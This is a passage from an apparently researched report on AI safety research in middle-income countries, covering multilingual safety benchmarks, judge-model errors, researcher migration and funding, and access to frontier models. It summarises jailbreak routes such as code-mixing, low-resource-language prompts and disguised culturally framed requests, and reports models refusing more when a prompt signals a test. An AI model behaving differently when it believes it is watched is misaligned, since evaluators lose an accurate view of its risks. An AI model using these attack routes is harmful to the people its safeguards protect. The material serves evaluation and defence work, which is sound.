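The same habit misled the judge, which tended to accept any answer that contained a warning. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These rates understate the problem, because most answers are harmless and easy to grade. On 400 Japanese prompts, the annotators judged 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. It caught 11 of the other model's 30 unacceptable answers. The judge raised no false alarms, so it could still serve as a first filter, but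 on its own it would have missed more than half of the two models' unacceptable answers.

The exercise has serious limits, most of which Vij and colleagues acknowledge. The results come from a single run per language, although the team repeated some English and Japanese runs and found them consistent enough. Most languages had few annotators, and Telugu and Farsi had only one each. South Korea had four reviewers, who sometimes disagreed and changed their minds on a second reading. In Japan, and possibly elsewhere, annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which probably made agreement look higher than it was.

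The tests also differed between languages. Canada's team translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, and none of these were jailbreaking prompts. The models also often replied in a different language from the prompt. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so a Telugu score mostly measures how the model responds to Telugu questions and is much weaker evidence of what it writes in Telugu. Some Telugu answers were counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. The 10 to 15% gap is therefore a rough estimate, and it comes from two models that are now old.

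### When local law changes the right answer

The Cantonese test shows that the right response to a prompt depends on more than its language. One prompt tested whether a model would help a user infringe copyright in T. S. Eliot's work. The translator wrote the prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese, but the annotator judged the answers for Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright in Canada expired on 1 January 2016, 50 years after his death. The request was therefore legal in Canada, and refusing it would have been a mistake.

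In a country that protects works for 70 years after the author's death, the same request would be an infringement until the end of 2035. A Cantonese speaker could be in either kind of country. Canada's team recommended considering regional and cultural context when choosing prompts for future exercises. That requires a lawyer or an informed resident as well as a translator, and testers cannot use one answer key for every country that shares a language.

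### XL-SafetyBench

XL-SafetyBench, which the Korean telecoms company KT announced in June 2026, is a safety benchmark built around individual countries rather than translations. According to 서 (2026), in *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*, South Korea's AI Safety Institute helped to incorporate national laws, institutions and culture into the evaluation. The benchmark covers the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and three middle-income countries: India, Indonesia and Türkiye.

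The dataset has 5,500 prompts, 550 per country. For each country, 450 prompts disguise a harmful request set in that country. The other 100 are ordinary requests that contain a cultural mistake, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, where many people find this disrespectful. Language models drafted the prompts. Two native speakers per country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, rejected bad candidates and ranked the rest.

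Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models and 27 built for particular countries. Among the leading models, the success rate of the disguised requests depended far more on the developer than on the country. Across all ten countries, the requests succeeded on average 2.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8% against Mistral Large 3. Across the models, the average was 34.5% for the United States, 42.2% for India, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the UAE, so the requests did not succeed most often for the poorer countries.

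The leading models identified the cultural mistake in 69.5% of American scenarios but only 37.7% of Indian and 38.5% of Turkish ones. They often failed to use relevant knowledge they had. Across all countries, they identified 83.2% of the mistakes when a short question was about the custom itself, but 49.9% when the mistake was a detail in a longer request.

Training a model locally did not solve this. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, detected 7% of the Indian mistakes, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, results were 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points better with English prompts than with local-language ones. Choi and colleagues suggest this may be because much of the detailed writing about non-European societies is in English. Some local models also looked safe because they hardly understood the requests. Param2-17B, another Indian model, gave harmful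 help on only 24.2% of the disguised requests, but 72.7% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent, and it properly refused 3.1%.

These success rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the team kept only attacks that had already worked against one of three older models from OpenAI and Google. This selection may also bias the results against newer models from the same companies. Each country is represented by a single language, so the effects of language and country can't be separated. The team's judge model agreed with people on 82.9% of the disguised requests in the seven countries where it was checked, which did not include Indonesia or Türkiye.

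### Whether newer models have closed the gap

TukaBench gives the best evidence of change over time, because Akinode and colleagues tested several generations of models on the same prompts. The table shows results for English and the average for Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. An off-target answer neither refuses nor gives harmful help, usually because the model has misunderstood the prompt.

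| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful help, English | Harmful help, African languages | Off-target, African languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 17.8% | 39.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 60.7% | 16.5% | 23.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 83.1% | 5.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 43.4% | 13.9% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 79.9% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
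| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 44.0% |

The gap has narrowed in the strongest models. The difference in refusal rates between English and the African languages was 38.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 7.6 for GPT-5.2 and under one for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, still gave harmful help more than twice as often in African languages as in English. People and businesses in poorer countries have more reason to choose cheaper models like this one.

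A model that understands a language better can also give harmful help more often, because it misunderstands fewer requests. On locally written Amharic prompts, the share of off-target answers fell from about 50% for Grok 3 to 27% for Grok 4.3, while the share giving harmful help rose from 13.1% to 18.4%.

Small differences in the table may not be real, because a judge model, GPT-4.1, assigned the labels. On a sample of 1,500 answers, it agreed with the majority of three native speakers 79.8% of the time in Swahili but only 57.0% in Amharic. Newer judges were not much better. Average agreement across six languages was 65.1% for GPT-4.1, 68.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 69.5% for Gemini 3.5. Models have become much safer in these languages, but their ability to grade answers in them has improved more slowly.

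Developers publish some results of their own. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. This fits the narrowing in TukaBench, but Anthropic was testing its own model, and the list doesn't include low-resource languages such as Telugu and Yoruba. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 still noted that "output quality varies by language".

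### Low-cost repairs

Where researchers can alter a model's parameters, they can close some of the remaining gap by changing only a small share of them. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026), a paper from Indian and Dutch institutions, summarises a method that looks for the attention heads most responsible for harmful answers in each language. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on as it writes. Adjusting only those heads, about 3% of the parameters, improved safety in all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and preserved general ability.

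Code-mixing, the everyday habit of combining two languages in one sentence, can also make models less safe. In reported tests, harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in plain English and about 69% when the writer mixed languages. Mixing languages reduced the models' attention to words such as "violence" that would normally trigger a refusal. A correction that restored this attention recovered about 80% of the lost safety without retraining the whole model.

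Making a model refuse everything is an easy way to make it safer, so a repair also needs testing on harmless requests. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) includes such a test for a similar method and finds no sign of excessive caution. A version of the method restricted to high-resource languages did consistently worse. With that version, 23.39% of attacks on one eight-billion-parameter model still succeeded in a standard multilingual test.

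A university with a server or two could do this work on open-weight models, but not on ChatGPT or Claude. A guard model, which reads text and labels it safe or unsafe, avoids that limit because a local business can place it in front of any chatbot. *AfriGuard* describes African-language guard models with only 270 million parameters, a hundredth the size of the 27-billion-parameter model in the GPU-hour estimates. These models were still less accurate in African languages than in English.

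### Is language a comparative advantage?

There is a good case that middle-income countries can contribute to safety testing outside English. Judge models miss many failures in other languages, translation loses the meaning of some prompts, and local law can reverse the right answer. People who know the language and the place can correct all three problems with little computing power. Their work also protects people elsewhere, since anyone can translate an English request into a language in which a model's safeguards are weak.

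Critics can reply that the argument limits these countries to translation while others study the general problem, and the division of work in two projects partly supports this criticism. In the joint exercise, Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers, while Singapore ran the tests, wrote the annotation guide and analysed the results. TukaBench's researchers work at Canadian institutions and Microsoft, though data collectors in Nigeria wrote the original African prompts.

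Rich countries can also recruit speakers of a language without help from the countries where most of those speakers live. One native speaker working for Canada annotated the Telugu answers, and India took no part. Choi and colleagues recruited half of their 20 annotators through Upwork, a freelancing website. If a country offers only speakers of its language, other countries can hire those speakers individually and keep control of the research.

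But language work also bears on the general problem of alignment. A central question in alignment is whether the behaviour a model learns in training will hold in situations that the training did not cover. Comparing languages is an unusually clean way to study this, because a researcher can make the same request in languages where the model has had different amounts of safety training. This kind of comparison led to the finding that models recognise harm and still fail to refuse, which concerns how safety training works in general.

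*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) studies models' ability to recognise a test. The researchers gave harmful prompts to four models in English and five Indian languages, and varied the cues about whether the setting was a test or real use. In all 24 combinations of model and language, the models refused more often when the prompt openly signalled a test. Under the test signal, Qwen3-32B refused 91.5% of English prompts and 88.9% of Kannada prompts, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. With cues of real use, it refused 80.9% and 63.8%, a gap of 17.1 points. An obvious test would therefore have hidden most of this model's weakness in Kannada. Gemma 3, by contrast, refused more often in Kannada than in English under both conditions.

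Interpretability researchers have begun to use languages in the same way. Earlier work found that a single pattern of internal activity controls refusal and carries over between 13 languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that those languages came from many families but included too few with little data, and retests the claim on languages with less. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) traces refusal inside Sarvam-30B, an Indian open-weight model, because earlier accounts came almost entirely from English and from models with a simpler design.

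These studies need researchers who can design experiments and examine a model's internal activity, not only speak Kannada. The comparative-advantage claim is therefore strongest as an argument about where to begin. It fits Kenya better than India, because Kenya has fewer specialists and would give up less general research by concentrating on Swahili. India has many engineers who could work on any part of the field, and steering them all towards Indian languages could waste some of their ability. In either country, a grant that pays only for translation and annotation would leave others to choose the research questions. A grant that also pays a local team to design the test and analyse the model would let the team use its language skills to contribute to the general problem.

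## Where safety researchers train and work

A grant for a local research team is only useful in a country with people who can design and run experiments. That depends on how many trained people live there, how many arrive and leave each year, and how many research jobs are funded. Statistics on residence and migration are decent for AI researchers in general but poor for safety researchers. Nobody appears to publish an international count of safety research jobs.

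### AI researchers by country

The figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses data from Zeki, a firm that identifies AI authors and inventors by their visible output, such as research and new models.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Share with a PhD | Net gain or loss in a year | As a share of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 220,520 | 42.0% | +312 | +0.14% |
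| India | 50,460 | 18.5% | −203 | −0.40% |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51.1% | +62 | +0.18% |
| Brazil | 11,100 | 18.2% | −43 | −0.39% |
| South Korea | 5,960 | 42.5% | −21 | −0.35% |

Stanford HAI publishes the flows as 12-month averages. Every value is a multiple of one-twelfth, which suggests the underlying data are monthly counts of people, so the table shows each value multiplied by 12. India's outflow is the largest in the dataset in absolute numbers, and ThePrint calls it a brain drain. But India, Brazil and South Korea each lost about the same small share of their researchers, and Singapore lost a slightly larger share, at 0.47%.

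Zeki's data excludes China and every African country, so it has no figures for how much AI talent Kenya has or how much moves in or out. It also omits engineers who build AI inside a company and publish nothing. Students who leave India before producing anything, and first appear in the data as American researchers, are probably missing from the count of departures too. The true loss of talent could therefore be much larger than 0.4% a year.

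Other methods also put India near the top. *Talent In, Talent Out*, by the European think tank interface, draws on a dataset of 616 million workers and describes a "US-India duopoly in volume". But many of India's AI workers are not trained researchers. The share of India's authors and inventors who have a PhD is less than half of South Korea's.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, the main destination, has also fallen, by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. India's outflow shrank towards the end of the period, according to a chart description in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*.

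### South Korea's reported loss

South Korea loses 0.36 AI professionals per 10,000 people, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). At a forum in Seoul in November 2025, the head of a Korean foundation for women in science cited Stanford's figure as 1.36, The Asia Business Daily (2025) reported. A later article in the same newspaper, *AI Talent Now Key to National Competitiveness*, gives the right number but wrongly describes it as a rate per 100,000 people.

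The rate is the number of AI professionals who arrived minus the number who left, per 10,000 LinkedIn members in the country. It counts anyone who lists AI skills on their profile or has worked in AI. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a net loss of 0.35 for South Korea in 2025, compared with 1.28 for India, 0.05 for Brazil and 0.02 for South Africa, the only African country in the data. Stanford HAI warned in 2025 that LinkedIn covers a smaller part of the workforce in South Korea and India, so their figures need particular caution. Zeki's data also shows a small net loss for South Korea. The country does lose more AI professionals than it gains, but at about a quarter of the rate quoted in Seoul.

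### Safety researchers by country

The best-known count of safety researchers, an online forum post titled *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its author listed known organisations and estimated the staff of each. When a reader named some missing organisations, the author replied that the search had not found them. This method is more likely to miss a small group in Nairobi or Manila than a well-known one in London.

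For individual countries, the closest substitute is a count of papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 by the country of the authors' organisations. The United States had 11,829, China 6,772 and India 2,327. India's output grew by 1,481% over the period, by far the fastest among the top ten countries. India and China are the only middle-income countries in that group.

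Indian articles averaged 13 citations, compared with 48 for American articles. A second table, limited to much more heavily cited work, has 1,643 American articles, 100 Indian and 99 South Korean. India's average is low partly because many of its articles are recent and have had less time to be cited.

The American total is 21% of the world's, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The 1,100 people in the headcount could not have written that many, so the Observatory must define safety far more broadly than the headcount does. India's 2,327 articles therefore show that many Indian researchers work on something related to AI safety, but not how many study the risks of frontier models.

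### How people enter the field

Newcomers often start in a university reading group or a part-time course. The next step is usually a fellowship, in which they spend a few months on a research project with an experienced mentor. AI Safety Nepal's founder, Yunika Bajracharya, took courses with the British training organisation BlueDot Impact and became a research fellow at an incubator in Saarland, Germany, according to the *AI Safety Nepal* page on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects.

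Each step in training has far fewer places than the one before. AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit in Cape Town, has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. Over 1,000 people from around the world applied for the research fellowship it ran in early 2026, and ten took part.

AI companies run much larger programmes. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 65% of whom have published work from their fellowship. The company funds the fellows and provides their mentors, and the fellows work on questions it considers a priority. That is a drawback for a government that wants independent evaluators, but no local organisation described below trains nearly as many people.

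### Local organisations active in 2026

AI Safety South Africa's three-month fellowship was on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with people and with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists fellows from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil, and mentors from organizations including Google DeepMind and MIT. One fellow built a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can judge when to share private information with other agents.

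Before the fellowship began, the organisation's founder, Leo Hyams, had helped at least ten people decide to move into AI safety, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. They include a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a fellow at the research programme MATS, and people who have published papers at two leading AI conferences. The claim comes from a fundraising appeal, and some of these people might have changed careers anyway.

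**ILINA**, a Kenyan programme, invited applications for its *Junior Research Fellowship* until 27 February 2026. The fellowship has one track in governance and one in technical research. In *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, the programme asks for projects that turn evidence, such as model evaluation results, into policy recommendations for African countries. At least one former fellow, Sienka Dounia, later became a research associate at ILINA, specialising in technical alignment.

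AI Safety Diliman, a group in the Philippines, held a demonstration day in Quezon City in May 2026 for the first cohort of its governance accelerator. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance at AI Safety Diliman* (2026) describes projects on public discourse, labour and law. The organisers want AI governance to take account of Philippine conditions.

**AI Safety Nepal**, Bajracharya's group, is the smallest of the four. It sought $5,527 for a five-week discussion course and $5,500 for three months of mentoring, and planned to support three to five projects. Its whole budget is about half the cost of one fellow in Cape Town.

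### Who pays

Each fellow in Cape Town cost about $20,500, according to Manifund. Stipends made up 46% of that, accommodation 10%, travel 5% and compute 2%. When AI Safety South Africa appealed for more money, it could fund only six fellows, although it considered 12 to 15 ideal.

The appeal lists $381,000 in grants and pledges to the organisation and the fellowship. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, gave $117,000, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave $134,000 for research on evaluation methods. The Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $30,000. All four funders are outside Africa. The Cooperative AI Foundation also set the main research topics, though donors could support a fellow working on something else.

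Funding for this training can be precarious, as it was for WhiteBox Research in Manila. Its first cohort studied interpretability part-time and in person for five months, and ten of the 13 participants reached the research phase, according to Manifund. Its co-founder Tan reported that a $61,460 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and earlier money raised through Manifund would last until about August 2024, the month the first cohort was due to finish. Two weeks before the cohort ended, Tan wrote in *WhiteBox Research* that there was still no money for a second one and that the Long-Term Future Fund would probably take another two weeks to decide.

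A programme in that position can't offer a mentor a two-year contract. Local public money would help, but a Brookings essay on open-access AI in Africa reports that AI funding there goes mainly to projects in healthcare, agriculture and education. It advises safety researchers to seek part of that money by showing how unsafe models could undermine those projects.

### Visas and travel

Brookings warns that strict visa requirements and a lack of money could exclude African developers from the networks where safety researchers exchange ideas. It gives no visa refusal rates, so the size of the problem is unclear. The lack of money is easier to see in the Cape Town budget, where travel support came to about $1,000 per fellow. That would leave little for a conference on another continent after the journey to South Africa.

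Holding programmes in Cape Town partly addresses the problem, and the fellowship's organisers cited visa restrictions elsewhere as one reason for doing so. PIBBSS, an international fellowship whose previous cohort met in London, is also in the city from November 2026 to February 2027. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026) describes a cohort of about 20 researchers, each with a stipend of $3,000 a month. Local researchers can meet the visitors without leaving the country, but someone from Nairobi or Manila still has to travel and may need a South African visa.

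### A Kenyan researcher at a London institute

If a Kenyan researcher trained in Nairobi and then moved to London to work for a safety institute, Zeki would add them to its count of publishing researchers in the United Kingdom but record no loss for Kenya, which it doesn't cover. The Emerging Technology Observatory would credit their articles to the United Kingdom, and also to Kenya if they kept a post at a Kenyan university.

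Now suppose the researcher does the same job remotely from Nairobi. Kenya has one more safety researcher than in the first case, but no more capacity to employ them. The London institute still pays the salary, provides the compute and chooses the questions. A country can therefore have resident safety researchers without being able to direct any safety research.

Okolo and Raji argue that migration drains poorer countries as talented people gather around large companies in rich ones, leaving organisations elsewhere struggling to keep or attract staff. They cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. That is much higher than the yearly losses in Zeki's data, partly because it covers only top-tier researchers and is not an annual rate. It also predates most of the recent fall in moves to the United States. In a small field, even a few departures can do serious damage.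 For example, a training programme with three experienced mentors may not survive losing two.

Emigration may also benefit home countries, because emigrants can send back knowledge and contacts. Bajracharya trained in foreign programmes before a new group formed in Nepal. Foreign employers can also pay researchers to work from their home countries. The founder of AI Safety South Africa led a team of four that completed four paid research tasks for the UK's AI Security Institute. But these examples come from people who returned or stayed, and nobody appears to have tracked a whole cohort to find out how many did.

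National figures show that an outflow of AI professionals can reverse. Japan had a net loss until 2019 and has had a net gain since 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper mentions a special visa and efforts to bring Japanese scientists home, but the visa dates from 2023, so it can't explain the change.

How much Kenya loses when a researcher moves to London depends mostly on what the researcher would have done otherwise. If a Kenyan university had an AI safety post to fill, Kenya loses both the research and the teaching. If the researcher would have written software for a bank, Kenya loses tax revenue and a skilled engineer but very little safety research. Kenya has so few safety posts that the second case is probably more common, which makes creating jobs more urgent than discouraging emigration. Dounia's post at ILINA is one such job. The University of Cape Town may provide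 others through the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, whose launch was reported in fundsforNGOs' *South Africa Hosts Launch of Africa’s AI Safety, Peace, and Security Hub* (2025).

### What AI research assistants change

AI systems that write code, run experiments and analyse results could let a small team do work that once needed a large one. Stanford HAI's economy chapter summarises studies in which customer support agents using AI resolved 14–15% more issues an hour and software developers using it completed 26% more code changes. The gains were largest among less experienced workers, which is encouraging for countries with many junior engineers and few senior ones.

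Other results were less favourable. An early 2025 study by METR, an American research organisation, found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. METR could not replicate this later, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. It concluded that the tools of late 2025 probably sped them up, and the tools have improved considerably since. None of the studies measured safety researchers, who must also decide what is worth testing.

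Reliance on AI also poses a risk to training programmes. Software engineers who relied heavily on AI while learning new code libraries gained no measurable speed and learned less. Those who asked it to explain concepts did better. A fellowship meant to produce independent researchers may have to make its fellows do some of the work without AI, even when using it would be faster.

The Cape Town budget gives a rough idea of how an assistant could shift costs. Each fellow's compute cost about $410 and the stipend about $9,430. If an assistant lets one fellow run as many experiments as four, the programme spends about $21,700 instead of $82,000, excluding the assistant's fees, and compute is still under 8% of the total. If the fellow uses the assistant to run 100 times as many experiments, compute costs $41,000, more than four times the stipend.

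AI assistants help a small team a great deal with tests of fixed size, such as checking a model's safeguards in Swahili. Native speakers would still have to check the answers, because judge models' ratings often differ from theirs in African languages. In open-ended research, where more experiments usually mean better results, the advantage shifts to teams with the most compute. Lower salaries are one of the main reasons to do research in a middle-income country, but they matter less as salaries become a smaller part of the cost.

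Many African developers would start with very little computing power. Brookings cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, in which 1% had GPUs on site and 4% paid for them in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits.

AI assistants may also affect migration. US payroll data shows large falls in employment among junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to Stanford HAI. If research employers also employ fewer junior staff, fewer young Kenyans and Indians will leave for entry-level jobs abroad, but fewer will gain the experience that some emigrants bring home. The remaining jobs may offer a larger advantage, because a developer's staff can use its unreleased models as research assistants, while a fellow in Cape Town has to rely on released models.

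## Access to frontier models

Chips and trained staff are of limited use for safety research without access to the model being studied. Access ranges from typing questions into a public chatbot to reading the records of a model's training. Institutions in middle-income countries mostly have access at the lower end of this range, and the events of 2026 showed how quickly a developer or a foreign government can withdraw even that.

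### Levels of access

| Access | What researchers can study | What stays out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public chat or programming interface | Whether a released model refuses harmful requests, and how well it performs dangerous tasks | Why it refuses or complies, and what it could do without safeguards |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Whether further training weakens safeguards or changes unrelated behaviour | What changed inside the model |
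| Downloadable weights (parameters) | How internal activity produces behaviour, and whether a repair works | The strongest closed models and, usually, the history of training |
| Pre-deployment testing | Whether a new model has dangerous abilities, in time to affect its release | What in the training caused them |
| Internal models and training records | When a dangerous ability or habit appeared, and what produced it | The effects of wide public use |

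A programming interface lets a researcher's own software send prompts to a model, so it suits large tests better than a chat window. Much useful work needs no other access. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the two companies tested each other's publicly available models for made-up facts and for misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend.

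An outside tester sees only the finished product, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. The tester also has to know which model answered. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Developers also update and retire models, so a team that returns a year later to check a surprising result may find the model gone.

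Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Where a developer offers this as a service, customers upload examples and use the altered model without access to its parameters. A team in Nairobi could use such a service to test whether a few hundred harmless-looking Swahili examples weaken a model's refusals. But the developer can reject the examples, and the team can't trace the change inside the model.

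Pre-deployment testers get access to the newest model, often for a short time and on condition of confidentiality. Many of them use it through an interface and never see its parameters. They may therefore learn less about how it works than a student can learn about an older model by downloading it.

Training records include the data, the scores used to reward the model's attempts, and copies of the model saved at different points in training. With these, an outsider could find out when a deceptive habit appeared and check the developer's explanation of it. Companies rarely give outsiders this much access. Even modest requests can be difficult for a researcher without a famous employer. In the Brookings essay on open-access AI, Sienka Dounia, the alignment researcher at ILINA, described scepticism towards requests for model access as one of the difficulties of the job.

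### What open-weight models allow

Anyone with a model's parameters can record and change its internal activity. Such measurements, which can't be made through a chat window, led to the finding that models detect harmful requests in low-resource languages but still fail to refuse them. Changing a component and seeing the behaviour change is also better evidence of a cause than a correlation between the two.

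Researchers can deliberately train a fault into a model. They can, for example, train it to hide a piece of information, then test whether a detection method finds it. With a closed commercial model, nobody outside the company knows whether there is anything to find, so if a method finds nothing, outside researchers can't tell whether the model has no fault or the method missed it.

An open-weight model is a fixed file, so two teams can confirm that they have identical copies by comparing short digital fingerprints. They can then run the same prompts with the same settings and expect nearly the same answers. This helps an institute without much of a reputation, because others can check its results instead of trusting it.

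Openly released models attract research. The Wilson Center's *The Rise of AI in the Global South* found 95 papers from 2023 and 2024 that used Falcon, a family of open models funded by the government of Abu Dhabi. Its examples are medical triage and chemistry, so the count doesn't show how much safety research open models generate.

The other advantage of open models is permanence. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Explained* (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not apply the order selectively and shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks. The shutdown would have stopped any outside study of Fable 5. The start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign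 AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals in India for a $5 billion annual fund for domestic AI and calls to rely on open-source models.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, and the techniques that let researchers study a model's refusals also let users remove those refusals.

### Whether results carry over to the frontier

The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. A sceptic can argue that laboratories limited to open-weight models are studying risks that are already out of date.

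Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. AISI's tests strongly suggested a significant leap over earlier frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A team that had tested only open-weight models in March 2026 would probably have underestimated the danger.

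Old results can also make a problem look worse than it is. Akinode and colleagues found a wide gap in refusal rates between English and African languages in GPT-3.5, but the gap had almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between frontier models and smaller ones is narrower than it appears. *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a bug in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. Recognising a bug that someone has already found is easier than searching a whole operating system for it, so the demonstration doesn't show that smaller models match frontier ones.

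Indian officials made a similar claim with less evidence. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said existing models could do around 60–70% of the government's cybersecurity testing. Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) gave the same figure for a different quantity, the share of Mythos's capabilities that substitute models offered. Neither report gives a measurement to support the figure, and the 30–40% that other models don't cover could include the attacks that matter most.

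Explanations probably carry over from open models to closed ones better than scores do. Models from several families recognised harm but failed to refuse, so this failure is less likely to be a quirk of one family. A small laboratory can test an explanation on several generations of open models. If the effect is stable or changes steadily, the team can predict how the newest closed model will behave and pay for a few hours of interface access to check. That access would not let the team confirm the internal mechanism, and the team could not have predicted a sudden jump like that of Mythos Preview from such a trend.

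### China's draft export controls

Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, this research also depends on Chinese export policy. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

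A university in São Paulo could therefore keep using the Chinese models it has already downloaded. Its access to future models is less certain. A new model is not public until its developer releases it, so the exemption may not cover the release itself, and officials could delay or refuse even a simplified licence. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. In the meantime, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

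### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

American agencies came first among governments. Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, before the announcement, and the National Security Agency (NSA) received access, The Next Web reported. AISI tested the model that month. Wealth evidently did not guarantee access, since Germany's cybersecurity agency was in talks with Anthropic but had no direct access. Its Dutch counterpart said that the impact of the flaws was hard to verify without technical details, according to Gizmodo's *European cyber agencies feel left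 out of Anthropic's spooky AI party*.

In early June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) names 14 of these countries, citing the Financial Times. India is the only middle-income country among those 14. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that a small number of undisclosed Indian organisations received access.

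The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed within two weeks. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the order did not mention Mythos Preview, and nobody in the programme was sure at first whether the preview would remain available. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, found that Dragos and Cisco had kept access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join but ended up without access. On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

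In July, India's government was still seeking access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Business Today had reported that CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, would get the model, but officials were negotiating with Anthropic and the US authorities, and American export restrictions were a key obstacle. Meanwhile, CERT-In tested Indian systems with substitute models. It had access to a Mythos model by early November, seven months after the first partners, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

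Ministry sources said that CERT-In would start slowly and study the model's abilities and risks before using it more widely. That overlaps with safety research, but the main purpose is to find flaws in Indian software. An agency can look for such flaws for years without learning whether the model deceives its users or how its safeguards fail. To answer those questions, India would need permission to test the model itself and publish at least some of the results.

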